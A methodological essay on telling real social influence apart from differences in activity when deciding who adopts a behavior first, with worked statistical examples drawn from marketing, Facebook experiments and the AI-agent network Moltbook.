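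Following the same agents across many behaviors, as Du and Kamakura did with households, provides much better evidence of lasting differences between agents. If some agents consistently adopt quickly, given their opportunities, a lasting difference is the natural explanation. With one behavior and one adoption date per agent, the analyst has to rely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### Forecasting how many people will ever try something

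Companies face the same difficulty when they launch a product in a few test stores and want to predict how many households will try it. In a common model, each household has a constant rate λ of making its first purchase, so the probability that it hasn't bought the product by week *t* is exp(−λ*t*). The rates differ between households and follow a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and can represent many slow households and a few quick ones.

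If the distribution has shape *r* and rate α, averaging over all households gives the share that has not yet tried the product:

(α/(α + *t*))ʳ.

The average hazard is *r*/(α + *t*), which falls every week even though each household's rate is constant. With *r* = 0.5 and α = 50, it starts at 1% a week and falls to 0.5% by week 50. About 30% of households try the product within a year, compared with 41% if every household had a constant hazard of 1% a week.

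Some households will never try the product. Nobody without a baby is likely to buy a new brand of diapers, for example. The model can allow for them by assuming that only a share π could ever buy, which makes the proportion that has tried the product by week *t*

π[1 − (α/(α + *t*))ʳ].

Fader, Hardie and Zeithammer (2003), in *Forecasting New Product Trial in a Controlled Test Market Environment*, compared models that did and didn't account for marketing activity, such as promotions, and differences between households. They found that allowing for household differences was critical to accurate forecasts. Including marketing activity also helped, especially with fewer than 20 weeks of data.

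A model can forecast well even when its explanation for slow adoption is wrong. The next table compares two hypothetical populations. In the first, every household will eventually try the product, but at very different rates (*r* = 0.5, α = 50). In the second, 59.4% of households will never try it, and the rest all try it at the same rate, about 2.4% a week.

| Time since launch | Have tried it: everyone will eventually | Have tried it: most never will |
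|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 26 weeks | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 1 year | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| 2 years | 43.0% | 37.3% |
| 5 years | 59.8% | 40.5% |

Over the first 26 weeks, the two curves are never more than a tenth of a percentage point apart. Even with 10,000 households, random variation would be several times larger, so no one could tell from the data which population was the real one. The company would make a similar forecast for the first year whichever population it assumed, but a very different one for the fifth.

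The gamma distribution doesn't separate how often a household shops from how ready it is to try new brands. To make a claim about readiness, an analyst would have to include each household's category purchases in the model, so that the gamma distribution describes only the remaining differences.

Counting opportunities also helps identify people who may never adopt. A customer with a 1% chance of trying oat milk at each suitable coffee would buy 300 without trying it only about 5% of the time, so a customer who has done this probably has a lower chance. If a customer has bought only three suitable coffees without trying oat milk, the same standard rules out only chances above 63%.

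## Separating influence from being active

Measures of influence often count how many times one agent adopts a behavior before its friends do. A busy agent will score well even if nobody ever copies it. If a café regular switches to oat milk in March and a colleague who visits once a fortnight switches in May, their loyalty card records would look the same whether the colleague copied the regular or neither noticed what the other drinks.

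### How often a busy agent leads by chance

If one agent acts ten times a day, another acts once a day, and each has a 1% chance of adopting a new behavior every time it acts, the busier agent has a 10/11 (91%) chance of adopting first, which is its share of their combined actions. Over 20 behaviors that both eventually adopt, it will adopt first about 18 times, even if there is no link between the agents.

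The busy agent has a 73% chance of leading on at least 18 of 20 shared behaviors through activity alone, and a 15% chance of leading on all 20. An analyst who expected each agent to lead half the time would mistake 18 leads for very convincing evidence of influence, since a fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 20 tosses only about once in 5,000 tries. The agents would need to share at least 32 behaviors before the chance of the busy agent leading on all of them fell below the usual 5% threshold.

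The comparison can also suggest the wrong leader. If the quiet agent led 5 times out of 20, the raw count would make the busy agent look like the leader. But activity alone would give the quiet agent an average of 1.8 leads, with a 3% chance of 5 or more. If either agent is influencing the other, the quiet one is the better candidate, although it may just adopt more readily.

The 91% figure applies when the record is long enough for both agents to adopt the behavior. In a short record, most of the behaviors they share are ones the quiet agent happened to adopt early, so the busy agent's advantage is smaller. The next table compares agents with different activity rates to an agent that acts once a day.

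| Actions per day | Expected leads in 20 shared behaviors, very long record | Expected leads in 20 shared behaviors, 30-day record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 13.9 |

The busiest of these agents would lead at least 18 times in only about 3% of 30-day records, so 18 leads in 30 days would be some evidence of a real difference, although 18 leads in a long record would not be.

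For real agents, it is easiest to find the expected number of leads by simulation:

1. Keep the actual time of every action in which each agent could have shown the behavior.
2. Go through each agent's actions in order, giving each one the same small chance of being the first use. The population's adoptions per opportunity provide an estimate of that chance.
3. Discard any run in which either agent fails to adopt before the record ends, and note who adopted first in the others.
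4. Repeat this thousands of times for every shared behavior, and compare the real number of leads with the simulated range.

This removes the effects of activity rates, bursts and daily routines, because the simulated agents act at the real times. It does not remove the effects of differences in readiness, shared tastes or outside events. It also overcorrects when display is delayed. If two agents' decision dates vary with a standard deviation of 30 days, the busier agent would lead only about 51% of the time, and the simulation would predict far too many leads for it.

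Rankings of influential agents add up these leads over many friends. With 50 friends who each act once a day, the busy agent would adopt before about 45 of them in a long record, while an agent no busier than its friends would adopt before about 25. The "top influencers" ranked by such totals are therefore likely to be busy accounts with many friends.

### Seeing more and being seen more

Some of a busy agent's influence is real, because other agents see more of what it does. If someone follows ten accounts, and one posts ten times a day while the others post once, the busy account supplies 53% of the posts in that person's feed. Even if its posts are no more persuasive than the others, they could cause about half of the adoptions the feed causes. To measure how persuasive the account is, an analyst should divide the adoptions it causes by the number of times people saw its posts.

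Reach does not keep growing in proportion to activity, though. Kang and Lerman (2013), in *Structural and Cognitive Bottlenecks to Information Access in Social Networks*, studied Digg, a site where users voted for news stories and saw what their friends had voted for. In data from 2010, users with more active friends saw more distinct stories, with a correlation of 0.69. But very active friends increasingly recommended the same stories, and beyond about 2,000 votes per friend the number of distinct stories fell slightly. (The correlation was only 0.04 in data from 2009, which covered only stories that reached the front page.)

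Activity also matters for the people who see a friend's adoption, because frequent users of a site see more of these adoptions and have more chances to adopt on their own. For example, a site might have 100 heavy users, who each have a 50% chance of seeing a friend share an article and a 2% chance of sharing it themselves, and 900 light users, whose chances are 5% and 0.2%. In this example, seeing the friend's post has no effect on whether anyone shares the article.

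About 95 people will see a friend share the article, and more than half of them will be heavy users. Those who see a friend share it have an average 1.15% chance of sharing it themselves, compared with 0.30% for everyone else. An analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that seeing a friend's post makes people almost four times as likely to share.

Friends may also be active at the same times. Suppose two people first use a word on the same day, and the analyst treats the later use as copied if it comes within an hour of the earlier one. If they post at random times of day, each has about a 4% chance of appearing to copy the other. If both post only between 8 and 10 in the evening, that chance is 38%.

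Outside events can have the same effect. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. From the timing alone, it would look as if they were copying one another.

### Shuffling dates and friendships

Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian (2008), in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*, test for influence by shuffling adoption dates. They first estimate how a user's chance of adopting in a given period, *p*, depends on *a*, the number of friends who have already adopted:

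ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α ln(*a* + 1) + β.

The coefficient α measures how strongly friends' adoptions are correlated. When it is 1, a user with one adopting friend has twice the odds of adopting as a user with none. The researchers then shuffle the dates among everyone who adopted and estimate α again, leaving the friendships and the set of adopters unchanged. If friends adopt the same things only because they have similar tastes, the order shouldn't matter, and α should stay about the same. If they copy one another, shuffling the dates should change α.

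Anagnostopoulos and colleagues applied the test to 1,700 tags that people used to label photos on Flickr over 16 months. For almost all the tags, α was above 1, so friends clearly tended to use the same tags. Shuffling the dates barely changed α, so they concluded that influence was not a likely source of the similarity.

The test assumes that every adopter's date comes from the same distribution, which is false if some agents are much busier than others. For example, a network might have equal numbers of heavy agents, who adopt after 10 days on average, and light agents, who adopt after 100. If agents are friends only with others of their own type, two heavy friends will adopt 10 days apart on average and two light friends 100 days apart. With equal numbers of both kinds of friendship, the average gap across all friendships is 55 days.

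Shuffling the dates across the whole network raises that average to about 73 days, which makes friends' real dates look suspiciously close together even though nobody influenced anybody. Shuffling dates only among agents with similar activity keeps the average at 55 days. This removes the effect of activity if the groups are narrow enough, but not the effects of differences in readiness or of events that reach a group of friends together.

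On Flickr, unequal activity would most likely have produced a false sign of influence, but the test found almost no sign of influence. The null result is therefore fairly convincing as far as activity is concerned, though it doesn't rule out a small amount of copying. The researchers describe the test as only a qualitative indication.

Another test, which reverses the direction of every tie, gave hints of copying on Flickr. On average, 28.5% of a user's contacts did not list that user in return. If people copy the contacts they list, reversing the ties should change α, the measure of social correlation. Reversal barely changed α for the tag "graffiti", changed it slightly more for "grafitti", and more again for "graffitti". Two users are unlikely to settle on the same rare misspelling independently, so the difference may reflect real influence, though the evidence comes from spellings of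 only one word.

Activity can also distort a test that reverses ties. People may tend to follow accounts that are busier than their own, and those accounts would usually adopt first by chance. The ties would then predict adoption better in their real direction than in reverse, even if nobody copied anyone.

An analyst can also keep the adoption dates fixed and replace each agent's friends with other agents who are similarly active. If agents still adopt closer in time to their real friends than to the substitutes, activity rates don't explain the difference. Similar tastes could explain it, since people tend to befriend others like themselves (*homophily*).

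La Fond and Neville (2010), in *Randomization Tests for Distinguishing Social Influence and Homophily Effects*, separate influence from homophily by comparing a network at two dates. Existing friends becoming more alike suggests influence, while people who are already alike becoming friends suggests homophily. The method compares each change with what would happen if people made their choices at random. In Facebook data from a public university, both processes contributed to friends being in the same groups, and their importance varied by group. But two friends who joined a chess club after attending the same campus fair would still look like a case of influence, even if neither had influenced the other.

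### The doctors and the advertisements

An outside event can account for an entire finding of influence, as Van den Bulte and Lilien argue happened with tetracycline. They reanalyzed 17 months of data on 121 of the doctors in *Medical Innovation*, 105 of whom had adopted the drug by the end of that period. Their model estimates each doctor's chance of adopting in a given month from the doctor's own characteristics and social exposure in the previous month.

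One measure of social exposure was the share of a doctor's advisers and discussion partners who had adopted. The other was adoption among doctors with similar professional ties, whom a doctor might imitate for fear of losing status. Both measures, and Burt's version of each, were statistically significant. The odds of adopting were about two to three times as high for doctors with the highest possible social exposure as for doctors with none.

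Van den Bulte and Lilien then added advertising to the model. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, had a budget for two mailings a week to every doctor in the United States during the drug's first year. To track this marketing over time, the researchers counted advertising pages in three medical magazines and assumed that a quarter of the effect faded each month. Once the model included these figures, none of the four measures of social exposure was significant, while Lederle's advertising was associated with adoption.

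The advertising figures were the same for every doctor in a given month, so they can only explain why adoption rose and fell over time. Lederle's advertising and the doctors' social exposure grew together, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80. Anything else that grew over the same months, including talk about the drug that reached every doctor, could have had a similar effect in the model.

In any given month, doctors with more adopting colleagues were not detectably more likely to adopt. This does not rule out influence. With Burt's measure of direct ties, the estimated odds of adopting were about 70% higher for doctors with the highest social exposure, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

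The doctors' accounts also suggest that colleagues mattered at a late stage. When asked where they had learned about the drug, 52% named a salesman as their first source and 10% named a colleague. For their last source before adopting, 5% named a salesman and 28% a colleague, and no source was named more often than colleagues. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their model treats hearing about a drug and deciding to use it as a single step, so it could miss influence on the decision.

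Their covariates include the doctor's professional age, the number of journals received, scientific orientation, whether the doctor held a chief or honorary position, and whether it was summer, but not prescribing volume. Busy doctors would tend to adopt sooner, and if they mostly talked to other busy doctors, colleagues would adopt at similar times without influencing one another. The audit would have added to this similarity by recording occasional prescribers as adopting later than they did.

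Leaving out prescribing volume is therefore a bigger problem for the original finding of influence than for the later finding that the influence disappeared. Iyengar et al. did control for past prescriptions in their study of a newer drug and still found that doctors responded to how much their colleagues prescribed.

### Comparing friends with similar strangers

If people see their friends' actions but not strangers', their similarity to a stranger with the same tastes and activity level as a friend shows how similar they would be to that friend without influence. *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (Sharma and Cosley, 2016) uses such strangers to estimate how often people copy what they see in a feed.

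One method divides the record at a certain date and uses the earlier part to match each of a user's friends with a stranger who has taken about as many actions and whose choices are about as similar to the user's. Similarity is the number of items both people have chosen divided by the number that either has chosen. The stranger must be within 10% of the friend on both measures, so a friend with 500 actions needs a stranger with between 450 and 550.

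In the later part, they calculate the share of the user's actions that repeat one of the ten most recent actions by friends. They then calculate the same share using an imaginary feed of the matched strangers' actions. The difference between the two shares is their estimate of copying.

Matching on the number of actions matters because a more active friend fills more of the feed. The method also controls for the recipient's activity, since each user serves as their own comparison. It does not control for events that friends share but strangers don't, such as a concert two friends attend together.

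On the music site Last.fm, 1.5% of the songs that users marked as "loved" were among the last ten that their friends had loved. After subtracting the corresponding share for strangers, 0.3% remained. The estimates of copying on Flickr, the book site Goodreads and the movie site Flixster were also below 1%. Copying made up less than 15% of the overlap between friends on Flixster but more than 85% on Flickr, so an analyst cannot apply one site's correction to another.

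Sharma and Cosley also tested the method on simulated users whose behavior they knew. When users followed only their own preferences, it estimated that 0.1% of actions were copied. When 1% of actions were really copied, it estimated 2%. Errors of this size are comparable to the estimates for the real sites, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the errors exaggerated copying, which makes the conclusion that it was rare more secure. (That conclusion covers only immediate copying from the feed. If a friend changed someone's taste in music years earlier, the method would count the result as the person's own preference.)

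Less active Last.fm users copied a larger share of the songs they loved. They may be easier to influence, but their share could also be higher because they loved fewer songs. Suppose all users are equally likely to copy a song each time they visit the feed, and average one copied song every 20 visits. Someone who loves one song per visit then copies 5% of the songs they love, while someone who loves ten per visit copies 0.5%.

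*Improving control over unobservables with network data* (2025) assumes that people connect with others who resemble them in ways that no dataset records, so a person's contacts can be a good comparison group for estimating the effect of a treatment. This could work well for a training course that only some of them take. In a study of influence, though, the contacts may already have affected one another, which would make the comparison less reliable.

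Some platforms record who passed a behavior to whom, so analysts do not have to infer the source from adoption dates. In the virtual world Second Life, users could give one another gestures, short animations for their characters. The University of Michigan's *Second Life data offers window into how trends spread* describes a study by Eytan Bakshy, Brian Karrer and Lada Adamic that followed 106,499 gestures among 100,229 users over 130 days. The researchers found that the users who did the most to spread gestures were distinct from the early adopters.

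If only activity mattered, the busiest users would tend to be both early adopters and frequent distributors, so activity cannot easily explain why the two groups differed. The records still don't show whether a user who got a gesture from one person would soon have gotten it from someone else.

### Checking the corrections against an experiment

Randomized experiments can separate influence from activity. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (Taylor and Eckles, 2017) recommends them because homophily and shared events can substantially bias other estimates. If researchers randomly assign who sees a friend's adoption, those who see it and those who don't will be alike on average in activity, tastes, readiness to adopt and any traits that nobody measured.

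Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used an experiment on Facebook to test how well the usual statistical adjustments work. For a small random sample of user and web page pairs, Facebook hid posts in which the user's friends shared that page. Users who saw a friend's post shared the page themselves 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% for users whose friends' posts were hidden. Seeing the post therefore made them 6.8 times as likely to share the page.

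The researchers then replaced the experiment's control group with users who happened not to have seen a friend share the page, which is the comparison an outside analyst would have to make. In this comparison, seeing a friend's post appeared to make people 28.5 times as likely to share, an estimate that is 320% too high.

To adjust the comparison, the researchers first predicted each user's chance of seeing a friend share a given page. They sorted users into narrow bands by that chance and calculated how often people in each band shared the page without having seen a friend do so. They then averaged these rates, weighting each band by the number of its members who had seen a friend share the page.

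In the example of the 100 heavy and 900 light users, the heavy users would form one band and the light users the other. Adjustment would raise the rate for people who had not seen a friend's post from 0.30% to 1.15%, the same as for those who had, so the apparent influence would disappear. The results on Facebook depended on what the researchers used to predict who would see a post.

| Adjustment | Estimated effect of seeing a friend share | Share of the error removed |
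|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times as likely | – |
| Age and gender | 22.4 times | 28% |
| General characteristics, including activity on Facebook | 20.0 times | 39% |
| The same, plus earlier sharing from the same website | 8.8 times | 91% |
| The same, plus earlier sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 times | 97% |
| Experiment | 6.8 times | |

The general characteristics included how often people visited Facebook and how many posts, comments, likes and links they had recently contributed. Adjusting for these still left the estimate 195% too high. Adjusting for the number of earlier links to the same website removed far more of the bias, probably because that number reflects both people's activity and their interest in that site. An analyst who adjusts only for overall activity may therefore remove just a small part of the bias.

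The error matters more for some questions than for others. Out of a million people who saw a friend share a page, about 1,303 shared it themselves. According to the experiment, 192 of them would have shared it anyway, so seeing the post caused 1,111 shares. The unadjusted comparison gives 1,257, which is only 13% too high. A company counting extra shares could tolerate that error more easily than a researcher comparing the strength of influence across behaviors.

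The best adjustment failed in the cases where studies of early adoption would need it most. Few people had any history of sharing the websites that had been in the least popular fifth beforehand, and all the adjusted estimates for those sites had a similarly large bias. A new word or product has no adoption history, so an analyst could use people's records of adopting similar things instead, but Eckles and Bakshy found that even data on thousands of other websites did little to reduce the bias for the unpopular ones.

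This experiment measured the average effect of seeing a friend's post, so it doesn't show which friends are influential. To find that out, an analyst would have to estimate the effect of each view separately for more active and less active friends. If a view had the same effect in both groups, a friend whose posts got ten times as many views would still cause ten times as many shares.

The experiment also blocked only one route, since a friend could still send the link in a private message. It needed a very large sample because people rarely share any particular page. With 10,000 users in each group, the researchers would have expected about 13 shares in one and 2 in the other. They had about 220 million observations, which few people outside a large platform could collect.

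### When corrections make influence look too small

The biases described so far mostly exaggerate influence, but estimates can also be too low. Boucher and Houndetoungan (2025), in *Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data*, found that errors in the record of who knows whom strongly reduced estimates of how much students affect one another's grades. The same could happen online if an analyst infers friendships from messages. Quiet people send fewer messages, so the analyst would miss more of their friendships and might underestimate how much they influence one another.

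*Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data* (2026) also found that methods which ignore how students choose their study partners tended to underestimate peer effects, possibly because the unrecorded traits behind those choices are associated with worse outcomes. For example, struggling students may be more likely to look for a partner. An analyst therefore cannot treat an uncorrected estimate of the peer effect as an upper limit.

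Influence on adoption is also hard to measure because an agent can adopt a behavior for the first time only once. *Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) tested methods on simulated irreversible decisions in networks made up of classrooms or of similar people. A standard regression usually showed whether peers encouraged or discouraged adoption, but not how strongly. A method designed for such decisions estimated the strength with very little bias when its model of the process was correct. On a platform where some agents act hundreds of times as often as others, a correct model would have to include activity.

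## Checking a claim about which AI agents adopted a behavior first

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and its posts and comments are public and time-stamped. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents up to 6 October for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. Anyone with such a record can search for a phrase, sort the results by date and label the first agents listed as early adopters.

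Activity on the platform is so uneven that a list of first adopters needs checking. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that 46.3% of accounts posted or commented exactly once in the first twelve days, while 6.7% did so more than 20 times. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 137.8 comments per agent over the first month. That average probably leaves out agents that never commented, because 3.2 million comments divided among all 148,335 agents comes to about 21 each.

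It is also worth checking whether any agent adopted the behavior at all. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 Moltbook communities over 100 days and found that the communities' vocabularies grew further apart even though long-standing agents did not change how they wrote. Newcomers already wrote like the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed longer. A word can therefore become more common without any agent adopting it, which is another reason to date an adoption only when the agent has earlier posts without the word.

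### A constructed example with two lists

This example uses invented numbers. The platform has the same 100 heavy agents (ten actions a day) and 900 light agents (one a day) as the earlier examples. Fifty of the 1,000 agents, five heavy and 45 light, are keen, meaning that each of their actions has a 3% chance of being their first use of a new word, compared with 1% for everyone else. Twenty new words appear, and the record runs until every agent has used all of them.

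An analyst who doesn't know which agents are keen makes two lists. The *list by date* contains every agent that was among the first 160 users of at least 10 of the 20 words. The *list by action* contains every agent that took an average of 50 actions or fewer to first use a new word. The table shows the results of five checks, averaged over many such platforms.

| Check | List by date (95 agents) | List by action (52 agents) |
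|---|---|---|
| Members among the 100 busiest agents | 94 | 5 |
| Agents listed when all are equally ready | 96 | 5 |
| Members listed again when the words are old | 90 | 0 |
| Words used within the first ten chances, out of 20 (all agents: 2.1) | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Chance of using a later word before an equally active agent that is not listed | 52% | 74% |

The list by date fails every check. Only six of its 95 members are keen, barely more than a random selection would contain. The list by action passes, and 49 of its 52 members are keen.

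### Compare the list with prior activity

The quickest check is to rank all the agents by how much they did before the behavior appeared, then count how many of the busiest are on each list. The list by date includes 94 of the 100 busiest agents, while a random selection of 95 agents would include about ten. The list by action includes five, which is close to what chance would give.

A large overlap casts doubt on the claim but doesn't refute it, because busy agents may also be keen. For example, the list by date includes all five keen heavy agents, along with 89 ordinary ones.

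On Moltbook, past activity can also be a poor guide to later activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in its data and posted almost all of theirs on 5 February. Before that day, the four had written only about 250 comments in total. A ranking by prior activity would badly underestimate how many chances they had to use a phrase that appeared that morning.

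### Rerun the activity log with equal readiness

The simulation used earlier to compare pairs of agents also works for a whole list. It replays the real log as if all agents were equally ready to adopt. In the example, each action by an agent that has not yet adopted the behavior has a 1.03% chance of being its first use. The analyst then applies the rule that produced the list to the simulated dates, and repeats the whole process many times.

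With no keen agents, the rule for the list by date still picks out about 96 agents, about 90 of whom are on the real list by date. The rule for the list by action picks out about five. The real list by action has 52 agents, so luck could explain a handful of them but not most.

De Marzo and colleagues simulated the wiki where AI agents left each other notes, giving each simulated agent as many edits, on as many pages, as a real one. They wanted to explain why agents gathered on certain pages and did not rank early adopters, but the same design would work for checking a list of early adopters.

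Gaps in the log can bias this check toward busy agents. Price and colleagues could collect at most 100 comments per post, so they undercounted the comments of agents that wrote often on popular posts. If some of an agent's opportunities are missing, it seems to have adopted after fewer actions than it took. Spam causes the opposite problem because spam comments, like the weather bot's readings, add to the opportunity count without being real chances to adopt. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots had flooded 0.8% of the posts in their Moltbook data, and that these posts held about half of the stored comments.

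### Repeat the analysis on behaviors that are not new

A *placebo behavior* is an ordinary behavior that agents have shown all along. The analyst picks 20 old words, pretends they first appeared on the same dates as the new ones, and records when each agent next used them. The agents already used these words, so any agent that appears "early" must do so for some reason other than early adoption.

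In the example, every agent uses each old word in 1% of its actions. Agents on the list by date are among the first 160 users of about 13 of the 20 new words and about 13 of the 20 old ones. Agents on the list by action take about 34 actions to use a new word. They take about 100 to use an old one, as everyone else does, so they are early only with new words.

The old words used as placebos should be about as common as the new words and belong to similar subjects. If the new words are programming terms and the placebos are about cooking, agents that write about programming will look like early adopters. Taking both sets from the same weeks also ensures that outages and gaps in the data affect them equally.

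In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used a similar control on Moltbook to test whether agents wrote more like a post after commenting on it. They made the same measurement for random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. The results were nearly identical, so they found no sign that commenting changed what agents wrote.

Feng and colleagues tested whether agents wrote about the interests in their profiles by shuffling content among agents. They set a similarity threshold that 5% of the random pairings exceeded, and only 5.8% of real posts exceeded it. Without this comparison, the typical similarity between a profile and a post might have looked meaningful.

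### Give every agent the same number of actions

*Equal-activity subsampling* compares agents on the same number of opportunities. In the example, the analyst looks only at each agent's first ten actions after a word appears. The average agent uses 2.1 of the 20 words in those actions. Members of the list by date average 2.2, so nearly all their apparent earliness disappears, while members of the list by action average 5.2.

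To compare how readily agents adopt a behavior, an analyst needs each agent's first few opportunities in order, not a random sample of its actions. Suppose one agent posts ten times as often as another. The frequent poster adopts a word on day 10, the other adopts it on day 100, and both use it in every post afterward. If the analyst keeps a random tenth of the frequent poster's posts, the two agents have equally many posts in the sample, but the frequent poster still appears to adopt about 90 days earlier, because the discarded posts had already given it the chance to adopt. Random sampling does help when the problem is that adoption is easier to detect in agents that post more.

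Counting the first ten actions ignores the calendar date, and so do individual activity clocks. If a word is spreading quickly, the analyst should therefore also compare actions taken on the same date.

Subsampling also discards a lot of data. In Price and colleagues' data, 79% of accounts acted five times or fewer, so requiring even six actions would exclude most accounts.

A finding about frequent posters shows why samples of equal size matter. In their socialization study, Li and colleagues measured *semantic drift*, the change in an agent's average content between the earlier and later halves of its posts. Agents with more posts drifted less. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents settle on a persona early, but caution that agents with few posts may vary more because their samples are small.

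That caution could account for the whole pattern. The drift measure is one minus the cosine similarity of the two halves, where a similarity of 1 means that they have the same average content. Suppose that an agent never changes, and that any two of its posts have an average similarity of 0.25. If each half contains *m* posts, the expected drift is roughly

(0.75/*m*)/(0.25 + 0.75/*m*).

This comes to 0.38 for an agent with 10 posts, 0.06 for one with 100 and 0.006 for one with 1,000. An analyst could easily conclude that busy agents resist change, even though none has changed. Using five early and five late posts from each agent would make the noise equal across agents.

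### Predict the order for behaviors left out of the list

The last check uses words that weren't used to make the list. In the example, an agent on the list by date uses a later word before a randomly chosen agent that isn't on the list about 90% of the time. The figure for the list by action is 71%, so the list by date scores much higher on this check even though it is the worse list.

The ranking reverses when the analyst compares agents with equal activity. The list by date now predicts the order 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and the list by action 74%. With real data, the analyst could instead fit a survival model that includes log activity and see whether membership of the list improves its predictions. (In the example, only six heavy agents are missing from the list by date, so there are few equally busy agents to compare its members with. A score for each agent would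 make better use of the data than a yes-or-no list.)

Checking for consistency alone would not have exposed the problem, because repetition averages out luck but not differences in activity, as the earlier example of 20 independent behaviors showed. Any other lasting feature of an agent, such as the hours at which it runs, can produce the same consistency.

Few agents on Moltbook stay active long enough to be tested on later behaviors. *Form Without Function* found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had gone silent before the last two days of a 40-day record. Those that remain may be unusual, since agents that fit in with their communities tend to stay longer. The analyst could test more of the list by setting aside a random selection of words from the same weeks.

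### How studies of AI agents date adoption

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) is the Moltbook study closest to this problem, but it does not correct for activity levels. Yee and Koh looked for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used. They treated the earliest post with each phrase as its source and later users as adopters. This gave them 10,323 cascades and 8.6 million adoptions in just over three weeks.

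They then modeled the time to adoption in 100 of the cascades, using the number of times an agent had encountered the phrase as the only explanatory variable. Each additional encounter was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, which Yee and Koh attribute to saturation. But the model does not account for how often an agent posts, so it cannot distinguish an agent that kept passing up a phrase from one that hardly posted.

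The coefficients of their other model, a logistic regression, imply that the chance of adoption instead rises with each encounter up to about the twenty-second. The two models measure different things, but their conflicting results are a good reason not to read the 47% as the effect of seeing a phrase again.

The definition of a cascade is another weakness. Even a two-word phrase as ordinary as "good question" would qualify if two agents used it, and the first agent to write it would count as the source. Busy agents would be the source of many such phrases. Repeating the analysis on phrases that were common from the platform's first day would show how much this matters.

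*The Moltbook Illusion* traced six viral topics, including a mock religion called Crustafarianism and claims of machine consciousness, to the first account that posted about each. It classified accounts by how regularly they posted, on the theory that agents post on a regular schedule unless people prompt them. None of the topics came from a clearly autonomous agent, and the paper concludes that people were behind most of them.

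There are too few topics to support much of a conclusion. Two of the six first accounts could not be classified from their posting times, which leaves four. Only 9.2% of active accounts looked autonomous around that time, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones 68% of the time. Autonomous agents posted about twice as often as the others, which makes their absence slightly more surprising, but four posts picked at random would still include none from autonomous agents about 48% of the time.

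Price and colleagues looked at when agents arrived, not when they adopted a behavior. The earliest quarter of posting agents received 884 times as many upvotes on average as the latest quarter, and the medians were 21 and 1. Price and colleagues acknowledge that early arrivals had more time to collect votes and that the study did not correct for this. A fairer comparison would count the votes each agent's first post received in its first day.

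The wiki study largely avoids the problem because it measures what an agent chooses when it writes. De Marzo and colleagues took 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task, and recorded which form each agent chose the first time it needed one. When the majority form on the page differed from the majority form in recent uses elsewhere, agents chose the page's form 72% of the time. Writing often gives an agent no advantage in this comparison. But the result concerns what agents copy, and doesn't identify which agents are readiest to adopt.

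### Agents that act on a schedule

Many Moltbook agents act on a timer. On 5 February, the interval in the platform's instructions fell from about four hours to 30 minutes, which cut the average delay between a decision and the next check-in from about two hours to 15 minutes. If one agent on a four-hour timer and another on a 30-minute timer decided to adopt a behavior at the same moment, the agent on the four-hour timer would go first only about 6% of the time.

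Activity levels distort the order of adoption most when a behavior spreads within hours. Feng and colleagues found that on 9 February agents published 356,389 posts in a format for creating a Moltbook token, 96% of all posts that day. The format contains a fixed code, so a simple search can date each agent's first use exactly. But the order of those first uses may mostly reflect which agents happened to run earliest that day.

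Bursts of activity can also inflate opportunity counts more for agents than for people. *Form Without Function* found that 26% of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second among the 100 busiest agents it examined. When rerunning the log, the analyst can group actions from the same burst and see whether the result changes.

### Instructions that reach every agent

Agents on Moltbook regularly download instruction files from the platform, so its owners can change the behavior of thousands of agents in an afternoon. *Form Without Function* compared archived copies of these files and measured activity before and after each change.

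| Date in 2026 | Change in the instructions | Activity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9, then 4.0 |
| 25 February | A puzzle to verify each post, and looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176, then 31,629 |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, which tells agents not to post only because time has passed | Posts per day: 33,868, then 17,616 |

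These shifts would alter adoption dates even if agents' readiness stayed the same. If an agent has a 1% chance of adopting a word each time it acts, it has a 28% chance of adopting the word on its first day if it takes 33 actions that day, and a 4% chance if it takes four. An analyst who compared agents that joined before and after 8 February could mistake the effect of the limit for a difference in readiness.

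It is less certain that the instructions caused all of the changes. Every agent received them, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Two changes arrived together on 25 February, and the record covers only four days after the March redesign. For the audit, the cause matters less than the volume, which the real log already includes.

An agent's instructions can also describe the behavior. Many agents wrote about "my human", and *The Moltbook Illusion* traces the phrase to an instruction file suggesting that agents share something they had helped their human with. A list of the first agents to use the phrase would partly reflect which ones installed the file first. Correcting for activity would not fix that, so the analyst should check whether old copies of the instructions mention the behavior before naming any early adopters.

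### Agents that share a model

Agents that run on the same language model share many habits before they interact. On the wiki, an agent whose page contained only the lowercase "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time, and one whose page contained only "#4" wrote "R4", a term coined on the wiki, 5% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues attribute this to the model's own habits. Newly coined terms are therefore better evidence of adoption than capitalization or punctuation, which an agent may produce without having seen anyone else do so.

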